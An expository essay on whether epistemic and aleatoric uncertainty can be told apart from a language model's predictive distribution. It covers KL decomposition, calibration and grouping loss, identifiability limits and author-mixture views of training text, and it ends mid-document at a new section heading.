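# Can epistemic uncertainty be recovered from a generative model's predictive distribution?

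## What does it mean for a text model not to know something?

A generative language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, a sampling routine draws one token from those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, likewise defines a generative model as something that turns an input into a distribution over output sequences. A model's predictive distribution, written p, is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens or answers, given an input.

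Many people wrote the text such a model trains on, so each input also has a true conditional distribution, p*, which gives the rates at which different answers occur in the process that produced the training data. Nobody observes p* directly. Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

Suppose a model is asked whether to write "gray" or "grey", and whether a certain minor official was born in 1812 or 1813, and it puts 50% on each answer to both questions. Suppose also that writers split evenly over the spelling, so the first prediction is right and learning more would not sharpen it. Every document that mentions the official gives 1812, but the model never learned the date. The uncertainty about the spelling is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from variation in the answers themselves, while the uncertainty about the date is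 *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from what the model does not know. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the problem is whether anything else about the model lets an observer tell which kind of uncertainty lies behind them.

### What training measures

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −log p(y), where y is the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 1/100 costs about 6.6 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; 1 bit is 0.69 nats.)

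Two quantities make up the average loss on a given input. The entropy of p* measures how spread out the true answers are:

H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log₂ p*(y)

An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split 0.47 bits, and a single certain answer 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p* to p measures how far the prediction is from the truth:

KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y) / p(y)]

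When the two are added, the terms in log p*(y) cancel, and what remains is the average of −log₂ p(y) over answers drawn from p*. That average is the cross-entropy, so

cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

In a derivation for next-token prediction, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy term depends only on the data and that the KL term is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The model can make the same 50/50 prediction and have the same loss of 1 bit while the sizes of these terms differ. On the spelling question, the loss is all entropy, and on the birth year, it is all divergence. On a question whose true answers split 90/10, it is 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.53 bits of divergence.

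Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the two terms the irreducible loss and the reducible loss. To estimate them, they trained models of many sizes, fitted a curve to the loss as size or compute grew, and took the level where the curve flattens as the entropy of the data. This worked well for very small images, where fitting by model size gave 3.12 nats per token and fitting by compute gave 3.13. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, even with data from the largest models of the time. The method also assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the data exactly. It requires a whole series of models, whereas a user with one question has one model and one prediction.

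Developers still use cross-entropy to track their base models, which are trained only to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss on a fixed set of the company's own code. From those figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The test data stayed the same, so their entropy did too, and the identity above implies that the whole fall was in reducible loss. The curve does not indicate how much reducible loss is left.

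Most people use post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards. The pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The second stage matters here because it does not train the model simply to match p*. We can still write down the KL divergence for a post-trained model, but a nonzero value may reflect a deliberate change in behaviour, such as a house style that prefers "gray", rather than a gap in knowledge.

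Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching p*. A model is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, answers occur at the predicted rates. Suppose a model is given two possible years for each of 100 officials and assigns 50% probability to the earlier year each time. If the earlier year is right for 50 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated on this group, but it has learned none of the dates and its reducible loss is 1 bit on every question.

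### Where the distinction comes from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*). The distinction is older than its use in machine learning. The statistician Ronald Fisher insisted that not knowing the chances of two events differs from knowing that the chances are equal. Risk analysts put the distinction into practice. Handling the two kinds of uncertainty separately is a fundamental feature of the earthquake engineering method described in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, and it takes much of the effort in a hazard study.

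*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives engineers a pragmatic definition, under which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the model being used. The paper also points out that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the official was born in 1812, they should also think there is a 50% chance that two accurate documents both say 1812, because the same unknown fact determines what both say. If two unrelated writers each have a 50% chance of choosing "gray", the chance that both do is only 25%, because their choices are independent.

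Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to deep learning for images. They defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's weights, which enough data would remove. To estimate it, they ran the same network several times, switching off random parts of it on each run, and measured how much the outputs varied. When the network labelled street scenes pixel by pixel, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty rose on visually difficult pixels, including a footpath that the network failed to mark. They considered aleatoric uncertainty more useful to model when data are plentiful, but found that it could not by itself identify inputs unlike the training data.

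The standard survey is *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Its opening example, which is close to the one used here, compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman then show that averaging over the unknown loses this distinction. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for a coin, the averaged probability of heads is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

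Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Two groups of data points that overlap when described by one feature may become separable when a second is added, so what looked like noise becomes something to learn. Similarly, the even split in the spelling question mostly disappears if the prompt shows that the writer is from Leeds. So p* always means the distribution *given this input*. Majumdar draws the line elsewhere, counting a fact missing from the prompt as part of the task's own uncertainty. Retrieval could remove that part, whereas no added context fixes the answer in matters of taste. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argues that a two-way split is too coarse for the several quantities researchers have in mind.

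### Two formal meanings of "epistemic"

At least two quantities are called epistemic uncertainty. One is the reducible loss, KL(p*‖p), where p* is the true distribution and p is the model's. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) uses this definition, splitting the cross-entropy into the entropy of p*, which is the aleatoric part, and the divergence, which is the epistemic part. The paper assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent p*, since otherwise some of the "reducible" loss would remain even with unlimited data. Nobody can calculate this quantity without knowing p*.

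The other is a mutual information. In general, the mutual information between an answer and some unknown quantity is the amount by which learning the quantity would, on average, lower the entropy of the answer. In deep learning the unknown is usually the weights. One trains several networks separately (an ensemble), or samples weights in some other way, and computes

mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

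If one network predicts 90/10 and another predicts 10/90, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual-information term is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks predict 50/50, the term is 0. Unlike the reducible loss, this term can be computed without access to p*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same formula when the unknown is a clarification from the user or a retrieved document instead of the weights, and they call any uncertainty that such an "experiment" could reduce epistemic.

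The two definitions can disagree in both directions. The table gives both for an ensemble of two networks, in bits.

| Question and truth | Network A | Network B | Mutual information | Reducible loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, writers split 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling, writers split 50/50 | all on "gray" | all on "grey" | 1 | 0 |
| Birth year, 1812 | all on 1812 | all on 1813 | 1 | 1 |
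| Birth year, 1812 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 1 |
| Birth year, 1812 | 1% on 1812 | 1% on 1812 | 0 | 6.6 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the case in the second row. Each network puts all its probability on a different answer, so the mutual information is as high as it can be, but the average of their predictions matches the true distribution exactly. In the last two rows, the networks all lack the same knowledge or all make the same mistake. Their predictions agree, so the mutual information is zero.

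The mutual-information term equals the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to the averaged one. It would therefore equal the expected reducible loss if the true distribution were one of the networks' predictions, picked at random. Much of the dispute over the measure is about how closely real ensembles meet that condition.

### The author and the fact

Both definitions concern the distribution of answers in text, not the facts. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* for real questions by counting how often question and answer occur together in a body of text. For "name one princess in *Frozen*" they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. Both answers are correct, and the percentages reflect how often people write about each princess.

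Now suppose that an old misprint has spread and 70% of the documents about the official give 1813. Then p* puts 70% on the wrong year. A model that matches p* exactly has no reducible loss, because it has nothing left to learn about what an author would write, but it still gets the date wrong more often than not. Under the definitions above, the remaining spread (0.88 bits) counts as aleatoric, even though checking a parish register would settle the date. This mismatch between uncertainty about the text and uncertainty about the fact usually comes from disagreement among authors.

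Entropy over strings can also be high when there is little uncertainty about the answer. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean 1812 but spread it over "1812", "in 1812" and "in the spring of 1812". For this reason Tomov and colleagues, like many others, first group answers that mean the same thing and define p and p* over the groups.

### Why the difference matters in use

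If a system has to answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often defend using a single probability for this reason. The source matters when the system can do something other than answer. If it is unsure of the birth year, it can search an archive or decline to answer. If it is unsure whether to write "gray" or "grey", a search would return the same even split that the model already predicts, and declining would withhold an acceptable answer. At most, the system could ask the user which spelling they prefer.

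Tomov and colleagues give two medical examples with higher stakes. A model asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks should put all its probability on insulin, and a spread-out prediction is a warning that it may not know the answer. A model asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes should spread its probability over metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs, because several are plausible. The decision whether to trust a model comes up more often now that models act as agents, planning and calling tools over many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) say the practical question is when to trust such a system and when it should defer, re-plan, ask or stop.

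According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, current approaches mostly reject outputs whose total uncertainty is high, whatever its source. A rule that rejects any prediction with more than 0.9 bits of entropy would stop the model from guessing the official's birth year, but it could also stop the model from writing "gray" because "grey" is also correct.

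## Can a single answer distribution show how much a model does not know?

The 0.9-bit rule uses only the entropy of a prediction. Other rules could use the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, or the whole list of probabilities. Tomov and colleagues prove that none of these rules can separate the two kinds of uncertainty if p* could be anything and the rule uses only p.

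### The non-identifiability proposition

Let p be any prediction over K ≥ 2 answers. According to the proposition, the reducible loss KL(p*‖p) is zero for one possible true distribution p* and at least log K for another.

The proof is short. If p* = p, the divergence is zero. Now let j be the answer with the lowest probability under p, and suppose that p* puts all its probability on j. Every term in the KL sum except one vanishes, which leaves

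KL(p*‖p) = −log p(j).

The K probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest of them is at most 1/K, and −log p(j) is at least log K.

Any rule computed from p gives the same output in both cases, because p is the same. This includes entropy, the top probability and, when p is defined over groups of answers that mean the same thing, semantic entropy (the entropy over those groups). Drawing more samples from the model does not help, since it only gives a better estimate of p. In statistical terms, reducible loss is not identifiable from p, meaning that p does not determine it uniquely.

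The prediction p determines only a range for the reducible loss. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the loss is 0 if the true distribution p* equals p and 3.3 bits if the third answer is always right. Every value in between is possible, because p* can vary continuously between these two cases. No higher value is possible, because the divergence is convex in p* and is therefore largest when p* puts all its probability on one answer. In general, the range runs from 0 to −log p(j), where j is the least likely answer under p. The range is wider for confident predictions than for less confident ones. It is 0 to 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0 to 6.6 bits for a 99/1 prediction.

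### What calibration adds

The proof allows true distributions that would make the model absurdly wrong. A good calibration record rules these out only on average, as with the 100 officials whose birth years a calibrated model had not learned. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A calibrated 50% chance of heads is consistent with both a fair coin and a group of coins with opposite biases that the model cannot tell apart.

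Grouping loss is the error a calibrated model still makes by giving one prediction to inputs whose true distributions differ. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 60% to a group of people, 60% of whom do have cancer. It could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. They use a standard decomposition:

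expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is the average entropy of p*, so calibration loss and grouping loss together make up the average reducible loss. If the model is calibrated, only grouping loss remains. Among the inputs that receive the prediction p, the average of p* is then p itself, and putting this into the KL formula gives

average reducible loss = H(p) − average H(p*).

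In the cancer example, H(p) is 0.97 bits. The true entropy is 0 in one half of the group and 0.72 bits in the other, for an average of 0.36 bits. The grouping loss is the difference, 0.61 bits. The grouping loss has the same form as the mutual-information term, with the unknown true distributions in place of the networks' predictions.

Calibration therefore limits the average reducible loss to at most the entropy of p. For a single input with a 90/10 prediction, the reducible loss can be as high as 3.3 bits. Averaged over all the inputs to which a calibrated model gives that prediction, it is at most 0.47 bits and could be zero. For a 50/50 prediction, the maximum is 1 bit with or without calibration, so calibration adds nothing in the case where help would be most useful.

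Perez-Lebel and colleagues detect grouping loss without observing p*. They take the inputs that share a score, divide them into regions by their features, and compare how often the predicted answer is right in each region. If predictions with a score of 70% are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the model has failed to account for a difference between them. The differences between regions give only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the true probabilities may also vary within a region. There is no matching upper bound, so finding no differences does not rule out grouping loss.

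They used this method to test 15 vision models and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on unusual renditions of objects, such as paintings and toys, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics missing from its fine-tuning data, but they found no evidence of it on the topics it had trained on. Recalibration, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at that score, did not remove the problem, because inputs that shared an old score also share the new one. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also found substantial grouping loss in the confidence scores of large language models, with different behaviour across subgroups defined by popularity.

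### What single answers can establish

Dividing inputs by their features uses more information than p alone. Even with plenty of data and good features, though, it is hard to find all the grouping loss because training data usually contain only one answer for each input.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates this with X-rays. For a large set of scans of injured bones, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan in the set may be ambiguous, or half of the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If no scan appears twice and each has one label, half the labels are yes and half are no in both cases.

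The same difficulty affects any probability assigned to an individual. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of the chance that a woman called Alice will die within the next 12 months. Nobody can measure that chance, but one can measure the death rate in a large group that includes her and reject a model whose average prediction for the group is wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) formalises what it means to pass such tests. A model passes if no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn using the model's probabilities. If the class includes every efficient computation, nobody can feasibly refute the model by observing outcomes.

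*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on what a procedure can guarantee when it has only one answer per yes-or-no question. Let π(x) be the true probability that the answer to question x is "yes". Suppose a procedure uses n questions, with one answer each, to output an interval for π(x) at a new question. Suppose also that the interval contains π(x) at least 90% of the time, averaged over questions, whatever the true distribution is. If questions never repeat, the interval must also contain the new question's *answer*, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

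As in the X-ray example, the data look the same whether every question has a fixed answer or the answers are coin flips. If the answers are fixed, π(x) is 0 or 1, and a valid interval has to include the correct endpoint. If they are coin flips, π(x) is 0.5, but the procedure cannot distinguish the two cases, so its intervals still have to reach the endpoints.

Barber also calculates the interval's minimum expected length. If π(x) is 0.5 for every question, the minimum is 0.9 out of a possible 1, however large n is. It falls to 0.5 if π(x) is 0.9 for every question, and to 0.05 if π(x) is 0.99, so precise guarantees are possible only where the answers are nearly certain.

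A network trained on a single answer per input could still match p* exactly, but we could not verify this from the data without further assumptions. The usual assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar answer probabilities. Answers to similar inputs can then substitute for repeated answers to the same input. This seems reasonable for spelling habits but much less so for birth years, since two officials with similar names and careers may have been born decades apart.

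Actual repeats also help, even when there are few of them. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) consider n examples whose inputs are drawn from M equally likely possibilities. They find that the width of the shortest achievable interval scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so it can shrink towards zero once M is well below n². With a million examples and 100 million possible questions, most questions never appear in the data, but about 5,000 pairs of examples share a question. Comparing the answers within those pairs lets us subtract the noise in the answers from the model's apparent error. However, the interval they construct extends equally far around the model's estimate for every question, so it limits the model's typical error but doesn't identify the questions on which the model is ignorant.

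### When every question has one right answer

An assumption about p* can supply information that the data alone cannot. Suppose every question has a single answer y*, so that H(p*) = 0. All but one of the terms in the KL sum are again zero, so the reducible loss is −log p(y*), which is also the ordinary training loss on that question. A user who does not know y* still cannot calculate this loss, but Tomov and colleagues derive two bounds, in nats, that relate it to the entropy of p.

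High entropy guarantees ignorance, because when p is spread out, no answer can have a high probability, including the right one. A uniform prediction over four answers gives each a probability of 1/4, so the reducible loss is 1.39 nats (2 bits) whichever is right. More generally, the loss is at least minus the logarithm of the highest probability that any answer can have at that entropy. For example, if the entropy over four answers is at least 1 nat, the top probability is at most about 0.67, so the loss is at least 0.40 nats.

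Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. With p = (0.95, 0.05), the loss is 0.05 nats if the favoured answer is right and 3.0 nats if it is wrong, and p alone does not rule out the second case. The model's average loss limits how often such errors can occur. Suppose the average is 0.3 nats and 80% of predictions are at least as confident as 95/5. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 3.0 nats, so at most 10% of all questions can be confident mistakes. At least 87.5% of the confident predictions must then be right. If the average loss were 1.5 nats and only half of the predictions were confident, the same calculation would not guarantee that any confident prediction was right. The bound also does not apply to a user whose questions are harder than those used to measure the average.

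Tomov and colleagues point out that the obstacle is not variation in the answers as such, but not knowing how much of it there is. If we knew that p* was uniform over the K answers, we could calculate the reducible loss exactly from p:

KL(p*‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(y).

Low entropy would then be the sign of ignorance. The table compares the two assumptions, in nats.

| Prediction | Entropy of p | Reducible loss if one answer is always right | Reducible loss if the true split is 50/50 |
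|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.05 or 3.0 | 0.83 |

This helps explain why uncertainty scores that do well on trivia questions did much worse on questions with several correct answers in Tomov and colleagues' experiments. The assumption also fails when a question has one true answer but the documents disagree, as with the misprinted birth year.

### Is the proposition only a worst case?

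One could object that the proposition proves very little. It shows that both extremes are possible for any p, but not how often each occurs. So p could still be evidence of how much the model does not know, even though we cannot deduce that amount from p.

A single prediction is evidence of how much a model does not know, but the expected amount also depends on which questions people ask. Suppose a model receives factual questions, on which all documents agree, and style questions, on which writers split evenly. It predicts 50/50 on 5% of the factual questions and 50% of the style questions, so seeing a 50/50 prediction lowers the odds that the question is factual by a factor of ten. The reducible loss of that prediction is 1 bit on a factual question and 0 on a style question. If users ask equally many of each, 9% of the 50/50 predictions come from factual questions, and the expected reducible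 loss is 0.09 bits. If 95% of the questions are factual, that share rises to 66% and the expected reducible loss to 0.66 bits, about seven times as much.

There is evidence that p is informative in this way for real text. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared small language models with larger ones from the same family, using the larger model as a stand-in for p*. They counted the small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the large model was not uncertain. The stand-in is imperfect because the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. The entropies of the two models' predictions were strongly correlated, so a spread-out prediction from the small model was often a sign that the text really could continue in several ways.

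They then removed most of that correlation by using only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, and balancing the sample so that the large model was nearly certain on half of them and about as uncertain as the small model on the other half. For a model with 7 billion parameters paired with one of 30 billion, the best entropy threshold separated the two kinds of token with an AUC of 0.54. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) Entropy was nearly useless on this sample, so its earlier usefulness had come mainly from how the two kinds of token are distributed in ordinary text.

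The experiment tested entropy, but the full list of candidate answers may be more informative. A prediction split between two years probably concerns a fact, while one split between "gray" and "grey" probably does not. But this inference requires a prior over kinds of question, in this case knowledge of what years and spellings are usually like.

For a calibrated model, the grouping loss formula gives the average reducible loss at p as H(p) minus the average entropy of p* among the inputs that receive the prediction p. The prior must supply this average entropy, because single answers cannot determine it without further assumptions, as the X-ray example shows. The average must also reflect the questions people ask, since an estimate from trivia will be wrong for requests for style advice. Even a correct average does not measure how much the model does not know about the particular question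 a user asks, such as one about a minor official.

### What could break the tie

A second independent answer to the same input would help show how much a model does not know. If two doctors label each X-ray, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. Johnson and colleagues prove that Barber's impossibility result does not apply to data with paired answers.

Another source is information about the input that the model has processed but p does not show. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the small model's internal activations, and it scored 0.94 on the balanced tokens where entropy scored 0.54. They needed the larger model to label the training examples, so this method also relies on an outside reference for what is knowable.

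New data can remove a model's ignorance only if they are relevant to the question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model trains only on one kind of input, whose labels are fair coin flips regardless of the hidden bit. It then has to predict the label of a second kind of input, where the label equals the hidden bit. Its uncertainty about that label stays at 1 bit however many training examples it sees, but a single example of the second kind would remove the uncertainty completely.

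Young also works out what happens when the training data contain a few relevant examples. Suppose one example in a million is relevant, and its label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. After 780,000 examples, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains, measured as the mutual information between the answer and the hidden bit.

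## What does variation mean when many authors wrote the training text?

So far, p* has stood for a single distribution of answers to each input, but many people contribute to that distribution. A simple model of a corpus has two steps. Chance picks an unseen author or type of document, z, and the text then comes from that author's own distribution, p_z. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe dialogue this way, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. The distribution of answers y to a prompt x is then an average over authors:

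p*(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) p_z(y | x)

Here P(z | x) is the probability that the writer is z, given the prompt x. It depends on the prompt because the wording is evidence about who is writing. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains that when sequences come from a two-step process like this, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the same mixture, with the weights updated by Bayes' rule after every token. Next-token training therefore rewards inferring the author, even if the data has no author labels.

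Suppose that writers disagree about the birth year of the minor official. Of the authors who mention him, 60% follow one tradition and write "1812" with probability 0.95, and "1813" otherwise. The other 40% follow a rival tradition and write "1812" with probability 0.05. A model that has learned all this predicts "1812" with probability

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

The entropy of a 59/41 split is 0.68 nats. Each author's distribution has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, because an author nearly always writes the same year. The difference, 0.48 nats, is the mutual information between the answer and the author. It has the same form as the mutual-information term for an ensemble, but it averages over authors instead of networks, so it arises even with a single perfect model.

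As with the misprinted birth year, the model matches p* and so has no reducible loss. All 0.68 nats count as aleatoric, although the date remains unsettled. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about a disputed proposition, and that only the individual authors it simulates have beliefs.

### Four reasons for a spread-out prediction

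p* may be spread out because people word things differently, as well as because they hold conflicting beliefs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model asked about digit 5641 of π. It may assign a low probability to "That is 7" because it does not know the digit, or because "Sure, it's an odd number" is also a plausible reply. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, trace such variation to the writer's choice of what to communicate and how to phrase it. A translator has little freedom over what to communicate, while someone replying in a conversation has plenty over both. This variation can arise even if neither the author nor the model is ignorant of anything in the world, because the prompt doesn't determine which sentence comes next. Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in phrasing, but "7" and "an odd number" remain separate answers.

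When authors hold conflicting beliefs about a date, the prompt doesn't determine which tradition the author follows. Each author is nearly certain, although one camp is wrong. The true date is still unknown, and the 60% majority may be weak evidence for it because writers copy from one another.

Authors may also be guessing. Suppose that nobody knows the date and every author independently writes "1812" with probability 0.59. The model's prediction is the same as before, but now the average entropy within an author is the full 0.68 nats and the information about the author is zero, so finding out who is writing would not help. A model that imitates these authors perfectly reproduces their ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. Real models may not imitate people that closely. Kang and colleagues note that base models reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often, because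 it is hard to get a model to "unknow" what it has learned.

Finally, the author may know something that is missing from the model's input. A clerk who copies a date of birth from a certificate is certain of it, but a model given only the form has to spread its prediction over every plausible date. Giulianelli and colleagues found a case of this in stories from an online forum. One prompt asked for an entry in a fictional history book and told contributors to make their entries fit together. The human stories resembled one another because the writers could read the earlier ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was given only the prompt, and its stories varied much more. The researchers conclude that the model was more uncertain than it should have been. But a wide spread may be correct given only the prompt, since another group of writers could have invented a different world.

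### How context moves uncertainty from one kind to the other

Now suppose that the prompt also names the book that contains the sentence about the official, and that 60% of the books follow the first tradition. The true distribution is 95/5 for those books and 5/95 for the rest. A model that has not learned which books follow which tradition still predicts 59/41 every time. Its reducible loss is 0.35 nats on books in the larger tradition and 0.67 nats on the others, which averages 0.48. The table gives averages over books, in nats.

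| Prompt and model | Probability of "1812" | Entropy of p* | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official's name only | 59% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Book named, tradition not learned | 59% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Book named, tradition learned | 95% or 5% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The prediction and the total loss are the same in the first two rows. But the 0.48 nats of information about the author is aleatoric when the prompt doesn't identify the book and epistemic when it does.

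Context can also turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. In the original case, every document gives 1812, and a model that never learned the date predicts 50/50, so its reducible loss is 0.69 nats. An addition to the prompt might describe a pupil who has not revised and is guessing between 1812 and 1813. If such pupils split evenly, the same prediction is exactly right and all 0.69 nats are aleatoric, even though the model has learned nothing more about the official.

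### Self-delusion

Information that only the author has causes further trouble once a model acts on its own predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The two arrangements are equally likely, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize, so the model learns

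P(box 1) = P(box 2) = 1/2 and P(prize | box 1) = P(prize | box 2) = 1.

These are perfect predictions of the expert. But if the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it holds the prize, though the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, which would be correct only if the expert had made the choice.

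Their solution is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which they write as do(·). Seeing the expert open box 1 reveals where the prize is, whereas opening box 1 at random reveals nothing beforehand, so each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Besides the records, this calculation requires knowing that the prize's position influenced the choice and not the reverse. If the model's input includes the prize's position, conditioning and intervening give the same answer and the problem disappears. It also shrinks when the observations are detailed enough to reveal what the expert knew.

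The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a model draws a year from its 59/41 prediction and writes that the official was born in 1812. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.57/0.59, or 97%, that the author belongs to the larger tradition. This update helps keep the document consistent, since an author who writes "1812" once will usually write it again. But a sampling routine picked the year, so the model has no more evidence about the date than before. If the system then searches an archive, the model may predict that the archive will confirm 1812, because people in its training text often checked the archive before they named a year. For the same reason, a confident explanation after a date does not show that the model had strong evidence for the date when it wrote it.

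### Do models reproduce human variation?

A perfect imitator would match p* on every prompt. Testing this directly requires responses from many people to the same prompt, which few datasets include.

Giulianelli and colleagues used four English datasets with at least five human responses to most inputs, covering translation into German, text simplification, story writing and conversation. For each input, they measured how much the human responses differed in words, grammar and meaning, and compared this with the differences among a model's samples. The models' samples varied less than the human responses in translation and simplification, and more in stories and conversation. For instance, ten human translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples from the translation model used the same phrase. The translation model was trained with label smoothing, which is known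 to distort samples. In the conversation dataset, some annotators wrote several replies each, which may have inflated the human variation.

*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compares human and model predictions of single words. It uses 2,687 passage openings for which about 40 people each had supplied the next word. The measure is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and model answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common.

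| Compared with human answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| A separate group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 words | 0.82 |

The distance between two groups of people is large partly because the groups are small. To bring GPT-2 to the human level, Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of its distributions with human ones. GPT-2 did worst where the passage left the next word most open. Yet on a standard calibration test against the word the author had written, GPT-2 had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human answers. The two results are compatible because a model can be calibrated across many inputs without matching the human distribution on each one. The participants were also guessing how someone else's passage continued, and their guesses may be distributed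 differently from what authors write.

Both of these studies used old models. Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of more recent open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with its post-trained version. The models wrote the next human turn in conversations from five datasets. Base models were about as uncertain about real human replies as about their own samples, and on three of the datasets they scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how well two collections of text match, where 1 means indistinguishable. Post-trained models scored substantially lower, and their replies to a given conversation varied less.

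This is good evidence that base models reproduce the overall mix of human replies, but weaker evidence that they match p* on each prompt. MAUVE compares whole collections, so a model could score well while giving one conversation the variety that belongs to another. Comparing uncertainties can also miss errors on individual prompts. If a model splits its probability evenly between the correct birth year and a wrong one for each person, its loss on the true answer and the entropy of its own samples are both 1 bit, even though it has learned none of the dates.

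### Do models infer who is writing?

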